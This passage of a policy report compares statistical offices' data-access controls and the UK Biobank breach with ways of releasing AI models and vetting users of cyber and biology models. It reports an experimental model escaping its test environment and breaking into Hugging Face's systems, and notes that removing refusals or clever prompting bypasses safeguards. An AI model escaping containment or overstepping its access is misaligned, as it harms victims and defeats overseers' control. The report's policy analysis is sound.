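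The order of work is also harder to follow for model weights, because training has already determined most of what the model can do by the time a developer considers release. As with a dataset whose detail is fixed in advance, the developer has to take the model's abilities largely as given and ask which people and settings would make them acceptable.

### One model, three releases

Suppose a developer has trained Heron, a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. The developer tests it on 100 attack tasks. As trained, Heron refuses most of them and completes 5. Testers using clever prompts get it to complete 20. After fine-tuning that removes its refusals, it completes 60. Hospitals and security firms want Heron because it would find the flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

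The developer considers publishing the weights, sending them to 40 vetted organisations, or offering Heron only through an API.

| Control | Open weights | Gated weights | API-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | **Absent.** The licence can forbid attacks, but nobody checks | **Present at first, then weak.** The developer reviews each application but cannot see later use | **Weak.** Customers accept terms of use, and their requests give some idea of their purpose |
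| People | **Absent** | **Present.** The developer vets each organisation, though perhaps not every employee | **Weak.** Almost anyone who can pay can open an account |
| Settings | **Absent** | **Weak.** A contract requires secure storage, on machines the developer cannot see | **Present.** Heron runs on the developer's servers |
| The model itself | **Weak.** Anyone with the skill can remove the refusals, so the relevant score is 60 | **Weak.** Recipients can also remove the refusals and reach 60 | **Present but imperfect.** The refusals stay in place, and the relevant scores are 5 and 20 |
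| Outputs | **Absent** | **Absent,** unless recipients do their own checking | **Present but imperfect.** Filters can block some answers |

**API-only release** has some control under every heading, though several of the controls can be evaded. A criminal may get past the refusals with a clever prompt, lose the account when the developer notices, and open another under a false name. But the developer can learn from the attempt and fix the weakness for every user at once. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning through an API can also override safeguards, so Heron's developer would have to withhold that service or police it carefully.

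**Gated release** looks like a sensible compromise, and a version of it works for records. In *can open weight models ever be safe*, the Centre for Future Generations compares access for verified users to restricted medical databases, but warns that the idea would need careful new design for AI. The Five Safes show one reason. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, rate how much control a statistical office has over each of the five in several kinds of release. For files that registered users download, they rate control as low over settings and outputs and high over the data. The office removes detail from these files because it cannot supervise the user. In a secure research centre, it provides detailed records and has very strong control over the setting.

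Gated weights combine the weak setting of a downloaded file with the full detail of data in a secure centre, which a statistical office would avoid. Heron's developer could follow the office's practice only by training or choosing a less capable model for its 40 recipients, but they want Heron for the same abilities that make it dangerous.

After an open-weight release, the developer's only working controls are those in the model itself. Public data files are similar. In Green and Ritchie's comparison of three versions of one dataset, the open version has no control over projects, people, settings or outputs, but very high control over the data, which is fully anonymised. Bailie and Gong classify a public file's protection under outputs instead, because the file goes straight to the public, but they also find that the statistical office depends on what it puts in the file.

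Full anonymisation removes information. If a public file says only that a woman is between 50 and 59, nobody can work out Rojas's exact age from the file alone. Heron's refusals make the ability to attack harder to reach but leave it in place. Releasing Heron openly is therefore like publishing a census file with removable stickers over the names. Tse and colleagues say that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after an open release. Developers can also try to keep dangerous abilities out of a model during training, which a later section discusses.

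Testing the published version does not solve this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to users' modified versions. Heron's score of 5 would describe only unmodified copies.

The developer might still have good reasons to publish. For example, existing tools may already complete 58 of the 100 tasks, or defenders may gain much more from Heron than attackers do. Bailie and Gong observe that a project of great public interest can justify weaker controls elsewhere, even though public interest doesn't reduce the risk. Heron's developer should likewise keep the benefit of release separate from the risk. It can argue that hospitals need the weights badly enough to justify the danger, but their need doesn't make the refusals harder to remove.

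### A house of cards

The sharpest criticism of the framework appeared in Australia, where the federal government was preparing to write it into law. In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) reject the comparison of the safes to sliders on an equaliser that can compensate for one another. They prefer to compare them to a house of cards, because the failure of one safe can bring down others.

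A researcher might view Rojas's record through a secure remote connection that prevents downloads. The researcher can still record the screen, so the setting protects the record only if the person is honest. The check on projects has the same weakness, since the office relies on the researcher's own description of the study. The setting also affects the researcher's behavior, because people behave better when they know that someone audits their searches. An office that admits a less trustworthy person therefore cannot rely on the other four controls to compensate.

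Culnane and colleagues also object that the framework treats risk as fixed when the decision is made, although a file's environment keeps changing. They prefer the practice of cryptographers, who state until what date a key of a given size should remain secure and against what kind of attacker.

Culnane and colleagues object that the word "safe" reassures people without committing anyone to a standard. An office can declare a file safe even if an intruder could easily identify the people in it. The framework also gives no preference to strong techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change what an office publishes. They think an office that can use differential privacy no longer needs the Five Safes.

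### How the defenders answer

Green and Ritchie call part of this a straw man, because Culnane and colleagues read "safe" as an absolute standard when it was always meant as a scale. They accept that people can use the framework badly. One British government body, for example, describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", which they consider meaningless. But they blame the users for that and defend the lack of numerical standards. No common unit exists for comparing the protection a trained researcher provides with the protection a locked room provides, and even a precise-looking probability of identification depends on assumptions about the intruder.

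They largely concede that the five dimensions depend on one another. They write that the value of an IT control may depend on the user's training, and that a user's mistakes may depend on the IT system. They even criticise another author for treating the dimensions as independent. Yet Desai and colleagues, including Ritchie, had put part of their explanation under the heading "Dimensions are independent". The most charitable reading is that an office can discuss the five questions one at a time, although the risks affect one another. That reading supports the method of discussion but not the equaliser, because moving one slider may also move the others.

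The Australian Computer Society proposed adding headings to the Five Safes, including "safe lifecycle", for changes in sensitivity over the years, and "safe response", for dealing with accidents. Green and Ritchie doubt that more headings would help, but they agree that offices should plan for both problems.

Bailie and Gong defend the framework differently. They separate its theory, that five dimensions together describe disclosure risk, from the looser guidelines for managing that risk, and say that most critics have attacked the guidelines. They answer the objection that a single weakness can make a release unsafe by saying that an office could stop trying to add up the risk and instead treat the Five Safes as an account of when sharing is socially appropriate. This might suit an office that wants to know whether the public would accept the epilepsy study, but it would be little help to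 Heron's developer, who has to judge whether someone will use the model against a hospital.

### Which objections bite harder for models

The house-of-cards comparison fits gated weights well. Suppose each of Heron's 40 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights within a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 200 recipients, it would be about 87%. After a leak, only the controls in the table's open column remain, for everyone. A licensed census file can leak too, but the office has already removed some of the detail, and that protection remains after a leak.

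The objection about time also has more force. Culnane and colleagues want repeated assessments. An API developer who finds that Heron has become more dangerous can change the model or close it, but a developer who has published the weights can only warn people. The assessment before release is therefore the only useful one, and it has to cover future risks. Developers could name the attacker and the date, as cryptographers do, for example by saying that Heron's safeguards should withstand a skilled developer with a single machine until the end of 2027. Having to write such a statement would show that few developers of open weights could honestly make one today.

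The word "safe" could mislead, but this is a smaller problem because the word is easy to replace. AI developers already use "safety training" for the process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a reader might take a "safe model" to be one that refused them in tests. Green and Ritchie find that "dimensions of control" works better with the public than "elements". A developer who wrote "control over settings: none" would be hard to misunderstand.

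The complaint that the framework does not favour strong techniques is much weaker here, because no technique gives open weights a guarantee comparable to differential privacy. This is a particular problem for open release, which depends entirely on the one control that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

The default-open attitude needs the most adjustment. It corrects for the excessive caution of statistical offices, which take the blame for a release while the public gets the benefits. AI developers have different incentives. One that publishes weights may gain users and reputation while other people suffer the resulting attacks, and one that sells API access earns money by keeping the weights to itself. There is no general reason to expect either to be too cautious. Releasing weights by mistake is also harder to correct than withholding them by mistake, because a developer cannot recall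 published weights.

Starting from what users need does carry over to decisions about releasing a model. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient data off site needs a copy of Heron, or at least a way to run it locally. A student learning to find software flaws probably needs only the API. Heron's developer could look for the least restrictive arrangement that serves each of them while keeping at least one control that does not depend on the model refusing requests.

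## Access tiers and the vetting of users

Statistical offices ask more of users as the detail in a file increases. After the 2011 census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics drew several samples of individual records. Anyone could download a 1% sample meant for teaching. In that file, someone like Teresa Rojas would appear as a widowed professional aged 45 to 54, born outside the UK and living in a region of several million people. Registered users could get more detailed 5% samples. Accredited researchers could work on even more detailed 10% samples, but only in a secure facility.

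### One source, several products

The UK Data Service, the national archive for social and economic data, sorts its whole collection into access tiers. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and the US Census Bureau have similar systems.

| Body | Open to anyone | Under a licence or contract | In a controlled setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data Service | Open data | Safeguarded data | Controlled data |
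| Eurostat | Public use files | Scientific use files | Secure use files |
| US Census Bureau | Public-use samples | No general equivalent | Federal Statistical Research Data Centers |

To use safeguarded data, a person registers and accepts a licence that forbids trying to identify anyone or passing the file on. Some owners also want to approve each request. Eurostat alters the records in its middle tier, called scientific use files, to lower the risk of identification. It removes little more than names and addresses from the secure use files in its upper tier.

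The American system has a gap between public files and research data centres. The public sample from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, identifies no area with fewer than 100,000 people. A researcher who wants to study a smaller county usually has to apply to a research data centre, even if the county is the only confidential detail the study needs.

### How a researcher gets in

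Suppose the medical researcher with the epilepsy study needs controlled British records. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the researcher must first apply for personal accreditation, which requires either a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The researcher must also attend a course on handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years. Beginners can get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited colleague.

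The study then needs its own approval. A panel of the UK Statistics Authority considers whether the study serves the public, has passed an ethical review and will have its results published. The authority keeps public registers of accredited researchers and approved projects, so Rojas could look up who is working on such records and why.

Eurostat requires a university to show that it does research and can keep data secure before its staff can propose a project. The national offices that supplied the records also have a say in the decision. At the American centres, researchers undergo a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Foreign nationals generally need to have lived in the United States for three of the previous five years. Approval has often taken six months or more.

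A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information from the British records can go to prison for up to two years. In the United States, the maximum is five years and a fine of $250,000. These laws punish the disclosure whether or not anyone uses the information against the person it describes. A statistical office can also suspend the researcher without going to court.

### Anthropic's three tiers

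AI developers built up comparable systems during 2026, mostly for cybersecurity. Anthropic's ordinary models block some security work, such as checking whether an attack on a known flaw works, because a criminal might make the same request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, introduced in October, with fewer of these blocks for approved users.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

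Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify by showing that it was recently credited with discovering a published flaw or that it holds a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Each organisation can have up to 75 approved users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

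Specialized Access allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant jointly with the US government, sets no target time for the review and allows at most 25 users. Extortion, election interference and physical damage remain forbidden at every level.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Statistical offices seldom have to ask who a researcher's clients are, but Anthropic does because a tool for breaking into computers is valuable to many people besides the applicant.

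Many of the conditions concern the account, because somebody who steals an approved user's login gets the less restricted model without passing any check. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks, control their employees' devices and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic relies largely on their word for this. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

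Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that fails to qualify can apply again after a week.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Daybreak, which has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, complied with 1.5% of them under normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Daybreak Red, complied with 95%. Blue switched off the filters around Sol, which helps with more routine defensive work, but Sol itself had learned to refuse the most dangerous requests.

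A stronger model, Astra, followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but restrict its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then extend access later through Daybreak Blue.

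By late November the requirements were stricter than that plan suggested. OpenAI listed Astra as keeping its standard safeguards for most Blue users, with fewer refusals only in organisations also approved for Red. Users needed Red approval for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, another specialised model, required a separate approval on top of Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of customers would have it at first.

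OpenAI decides who gets access by considering the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could do for security in general. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to either.

Because OpenAI hosts Astra, it can change what the model will do for the public and for vetted security firms, though both use the same model. A statistical office cannot do this with a downloaded file. A firm that loses its approval can still use Astra for everything that doesn't require approval.

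### Vetted access in biology

In May OpenAI opened a biodefence programme around GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. The programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, gives free access to developers working on projects such as early outbreak detection. An early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders to catch dangerous ones. OpenAI also extended access to selected public health and biodefence bodies in the US government and its allies.

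The application form for OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* resembles a research proposal. Applicants explain who will do the work, why it matters, what it will cost, how the team will handle biosecurity and how others will get the results. OpenAI favors projects with a clear plan for sharing results. Like the British panel, it wants the public to benefit from work done under restricted access, but it doesn't give unsuccessful applicants detailed feedback.

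OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate two-tier route for companies and academic laboratories in general. The Research tier gives organisations doing advanced biology access to the newest model. The Discovery tier provides an older model, with stricter monitoring, for everyday tasks such as reviewing papers and planning experiments. Approval covers only internal work, and one laboratory's approval does not extend to the rest of its university.

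This is closer to statistical practice than the cyber programmes are. Discovery users get a less capable product because they have passed a less demanding review, much as licensed researchers get a less detailed file. Unlike a licensed researcher working at home, they also get more supervision.

### When a government chooses the users

In the programmes above, the developer makes most of the decisions. On 12 June 2026, however, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that users could get past the models' safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity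 and technology industries.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had previously had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only scheme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, only a set of American organisations regained access at first. Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, stayed unavailable for longer. The government was evidently more willing to trust a few known users than the safeguards.

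On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group at the government's request. Accounts differ slightly on who chose the group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) said that the administration had approved the roughly 20 partners. OpenAI did not name them. According to Quartz (2026), the public got the model on 9 July, after the administration had agreed to a broad release.

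OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including defenders. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, but the government was still working out how it would operate. British researchers can read the accreditation criteria before applying and look up other people's approved projects afterwards, whereas in June OpenAI's rivals and customers had no comparable criteria or record of approvals to consult.

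| Programme | Who can qualify | What approval unlocks | Who decides | What the decider can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals; organisations only for the upper two tiers | Fewer blocks on security work, up to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Some or all of the extra access |
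| Astra's advanced cyber functions | At first a few testers; by late November, organisations with Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | OpenAI | The extra functions, leaving ordinary Astra in place |
| GPT-Rosalind | Companies, American university laboratories, biodefence teams, selected government bodies | Biology models that the public cannot use | OpenAI | The models |
| June's restricted releases | Small groups of partners | The whole model | The developer and the US government | The whole model |

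### Closer to a laboratory than to a licensed file

Every programme in the table keeps the weights on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, so an approved user is in much the same position as a researcher in a secure laboratory. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, except for some organisations that were already exempt for its strongest models.

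The comparison does not hold for output checking. Anthropic's closest equivalent to the laboratory's practice is its rules for security firms that serve clients. A firm's staff may run the model on a client's systems, but the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Even there, the reviewer works for the firm, not Anthropic.

Red Team Access also gives broader approval than the British panel, which approves one study at a time. An approved testing firm can take on job after job, and Anthropic cannot easily find out whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team could confirm this without getting approval.

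The penalties in these programmes are also weaker, the main one being loss of access. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but a user who lends an approved account to a stranger may only have broken a contract, whereas the statistician who passes Rojas's record to a stranger has committed an offence.

### Weights sent to approved recipients

A developer loses all of this control if it sends out the weights, as happened when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. Meta had reviewed each researcher's application and allowed only non-commercial use. About a week after the announcement in February 2023, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people copy a file from one another without a central website. Meta sent takedown requests. That July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

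A licence still lets the developer sue a recipient who leaks the weights, if the developer can identify the leaker. Marking each recipient's copy slightly differently would help, at least until somebody alters the weights enough to destroy the mark. But a stranger who downloads the leaked file has not signed the licence. The developer might have a copyright claim against the stranger, though lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers.

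Licences work best against companies that can be identified and located and have something to lose. A large firm is unlikely to build a product on weights it has no right to use. Licences are less likely to deter criminal groups, which will not worry about lawsuits, or foreign armies, which are hard to sue. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade this.

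Parliament made it a crime to disclose confidential statistical records, and a legislature could do the same for gated weights. An employee at one of 40 approved organisations might copy a file despite a contract with the employer, but hesitate if the penalty were two years in prison. Such a law would make a leak less likely but would not help retrieve the weights afterwards, so it would suit models whose leak would be harmful but not disastrous.

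### Proposals for tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on demonstrated safety. The developer would publish the weights only if it had credible evidence that it could mitigate the risks, and would otherwise restrict or withhold them. Keeping access closed by default suits model weights better than census records.

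The proposal depends on somebody deciding what counts as demonstrated safety. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that no common standard exists, and that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A statistical office has no rival that could release the same data, since nobody else holds the census. The paper therefore recommends that AI safety institutes and outside experts set thresholds and that governments enforce them. Until they do, each developer will sort its own models into tiers while having a commercial interest in the result.

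The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, has made a similar argument for managed access to biological AI tools, in which developers check users and tie the level of access to the risk. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, after leaving data about viruses and toxins out of its training. It kept the largest version on its own servers. This is very close to releasing a public-use sample alongside a secure file, and it was possible because many protein designers do not need data about viruses. Developers of models that find software flaws have no comparable subject they could leave out as easily.

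### The cost of shutting people out

Any vetting system turns away some honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 20 of them are criminals, and a good vetting system rejects 95% of the criminals and only 5% of the honest applicants. It stops 19 criminals and lets one through, but it also turns away 499 honest people, about 26 for each criminal it stops. That may be well worth it if a criminal could shut down a hospital with the model, but it may not be if the honest applicants would have protected several hospitals.

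Vetting burdens some applicants more than others. A large bank can easily produce a security certificate and a list of qualified testers. Anthropic does not give Red Team Access to researchers working alone, however talented, and OpenAI has given them Daybreak Red in only a few cases. Statistical offices have the same problem with students and small charities, but can usually offer them a licensed file instead.

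Leading models often refuse requests from defenders who have not been vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported this as a common complaint about all of these models. One example came in July 2026 from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Software agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend, leaving its staff with more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first turned to leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

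The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the stolen passwords and keys mentioned in it, also never left the company.

The intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. So the rules for customers had never applied to the intruder, yet the safeguards on hosted models had hindered its victim.

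Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, thinks the main problem was that the provider could not check where the logs came from. If Hugging Face had been able to prove that they came from its own servers, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of proof, so it also has something to promote. Its method would still have sent the stolen credentials to an outside company.

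Vetting in advance would have solved part of the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response, but even its two-day target is too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Statistical researchers get accredited before they have a deadline, and their accreditation lasts for years. A hospital could likewise apply before an incident and test that the model will read its logs. But approval wouldn't help if a government ordered the hosted model switched off overnight.

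That risk also affects developers. OpenMined cites reports that the American interventions in June have pushed some developers towards publishing weights, because nobody can order a provider to switch off a model that people already hold. A government that restricts access too freely may therefore increase the number of models it cannot control.

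## Secure settings: letting people work without taking a copy

Vetting determines who gets access to confidential records. A secure research facility controls what those people can do with the records, especially what they can take away.

### How a secure facility works

Suppose a statistical office has approved the epilepsy study. The researcher logs in with a password and a one-time code, often from a location that the office has registered. This opens a workspace on the office's servers with the study's records and some statistical software. The researcher can count, sort and model the records, including Teresa Rojas's row, but can't copy them to another computer, and the workspace has no internet connection or email. Staff bring in any outside files the researcher needs, and the system logs what the researcher does. When the researcher has a table to publish, they put it in a folder for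 review, and staff check that it reveals nothing about an individual before sending it out.

Some facilities are supervised rooms. Staff can see who sits at each desk and can ban phones and cameras, but they cannot stop a researcher from remembering details from the data, such as that a Chilean-born vet has epilepsy. People who live too far away also cannot use these rooms.

With remote access, the researcher sees the same workspace on a screen at a university or at home, and the office no longer knows who is looking at it. A colleague may have borrowed the password, or someone may photograph the screen. But at 40 rows per screen, copying a few columns for 500,000 people would take 12,500 photographs. A few facts can therefore leak from either kind of facility, but nobody should be able to take the whole file as long as someone checks what leaves.

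### UK Biobank's years of downloads

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how, from 2012, approved researchers downloaded records without names or addresses to their own machines. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it when the project ended, but nobody checked that they did. UK Biobank organised its controls under the Five Safes and listed this contract as its "safe settings" control. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

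Some researchers released copies by accident. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish their computer code, and some uploaded participants' data along with it, mostly to GitHub, a website for sharing code. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

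The Guardian showed in March 2026 that such a file could be used to identify someone. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter used one volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find her hospital diagnoses. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), replied that the volunteer had supplied these facts herself and that he knew of nobody who had been identified unwillingly. But a relative or colleague could easily know the same facts, as Rojas's neighbour does, and would not need her permission to search.

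UK Biobank introduced compulsory training, daily searches of code websites and a tool that checks code for participants' data. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run the tool before posting on GitHub.

### A platform with an unguarded exit

UK Biobank had meanwhile built a cloud platform, mainly because the genome sequences of all its volunteers were too large to send out. The platform opened generally to researchers in 2021. They could not download the sequences, but they could still download other records until mid-2024, when UK Biobank moved almost all new work onto the platform and blocked downloads of the files it supplied.

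Researchers still had to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made. Nobody checked these files first. A user could open a protected table, alter it slightly, save it as a new file and download it as a "result". The rules forbade this, and the training covered the rules, but no technical control prevented it. The company that ran the platform looked for suspicious downloads only afterwards.

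In April 2025 medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for medical privacy, quoted a letter in which some of the platform's users had warned UK Biobank that a malicious user "could trivially export data". UK Biobank was already developing an automated checking system, and estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had also agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until checks were in place. The other records stayed on the platform without checks while it developed the system.

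### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed related to it. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

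UK Biobank could match the data to its own systems and work out which projects had received it. It traced one listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login. It traced another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account. In both cases, the person who took the data was not the account holder UK Biobank had vetted.

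The remaining case is still unexplained. A seller's screenshot showed record numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller belonged to a different project, at a Shanghai hospital.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The committee cautions that much of this account comes from the institutions involved and that UK Biobank had little chance to verify it. An independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without the tip-off. The platform kept logs, but UK Biobank began reviewing the archived logs only after the breach, and those logs may be incomplete.

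On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request. It emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them to expect access again in early May. Some of them lost analyses still running on the platform. The closure could not affect copies that researchers already held. About 1,200 projects still had downloaded data under valid contracts, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting theirs. Luc Rocher of Oxford pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that an audit of deletions would come too late for files already leaked online.

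### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

UK Biobank drew three of the committee's members from its own board of trustees, so this was not an outside inquiry. The committee nevertheless found that managers had been too slow to tell the board and the participants, and it made nine recommendations:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about any incident within 24 hours.
2. Be able to write to every participant on the same day.
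3. Commission an outside review of the security of all systems.
4. Review how researchers get access, how UK Biobank monitors them and what penalties they face.
5. Set up a permanent security team to look for misuse.
6. Get downloaded copies deleted, and audit the deletions.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into how easily someone could identify participants, including with new AI models.
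9. Reconsider how much risk the board will accept.

The seventh closes the route that the sellers used, but it will not recover data that has already left. The committee also described a less obvious route. A researcher might train an AI model on participants' records inside the platform and export the weights, and someone else might then prompt the model into reproducing some of those records.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the incident to argue that oversight must continue after a project is approved, and that audit logs and secure platforms need to be tied to institutions' responsibility for what happens to the data. The borrowed logins support their argument, because a hospital that expects to lose access over one shared password has a reason to stop its staff from sharing them. UK Biobank banned the hospitals only after the data had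 gone.

In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced a phased reopening from September. At first researchers could analyse data but not download any results. Staff would start checking a limited number of results later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied too. UK Biobank also planned to control uploads from untrusted sources.

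The September date slipped. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November, more than six months after the closure, that a security firm had approved the platform but official approvals were still outstanding. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening.

This kind of security can hinder research. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that developing new ways to analyse scans can take months of computing and isn't feasible on the platform. About 200 institutions had exemptions that let them keep working on downloaded data, and Thomas said work like hers would stop without an exemption.

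For any table small enough to download, the platform protected participants little better than the old contract had, because UK Biobank still depended on users to obey a rule against passing on the data. The platform did keep the genome sequences inside, and it let UK Biobank cut off everyone's access in a morning, which would have been impossible with 4,000 sets of downloaded files. But these advantages did not stop people from taking the data that ended up on sale.

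### Structured access to models

A developer can apply the same idea to weights by letting people work with a model that stays on its servers. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane called this kind of controlled, arm's-length use "structured access". The developer has to limit what people use the model for and prevent them from getting round the limits by modifying the model or working out how to rebuild it. Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to do this.

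An ordinary API is a simple form of structured access, but it is too limited for much research. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They found that insufficient access often held research back, but that needs varied greatly between fields. Some researchers needed the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, while others needed to fine-tune it or compare related models of different sizes. Many experiments also require a model that stays the same, because researchers cannot repeat a study on a version the developer has withdrawn. Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would give researchers only the access their work requires. A statistical office follows the same principle when it gives the researchers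 in the epilepsy study only the variables they need.

### Which research needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights with 137 papers that used closed models. It sorts the work into eight uses. The first two columns of the table below give the study's findings, and the third gives this report's view on whether a secure hosted workspace could support the same work.

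| Use | Does it need the weights at present? | Could a hosted workspace support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Yes, an ordinary API is enough |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | Yes, if the modified model stays inside |
| Examining the model's internals | Mostly | Yes, with limits on what leaves |
| Continued pretraining (further general training on a large body of data) | Yes | Yes, but the host must supply a lot of computing and accept the researcher's data |
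| Compressing the model | Yes | Partly. Researchers could test the result inside, but could not run it on their own devices |
| Combining it with other models | Yes | Only if the other models' owners allow copies inside |
| Measuring performance on particular hardware | Yes | Only if the host has that hardware |
| Other modifications | Yes | Often, if researchers can run their own code |

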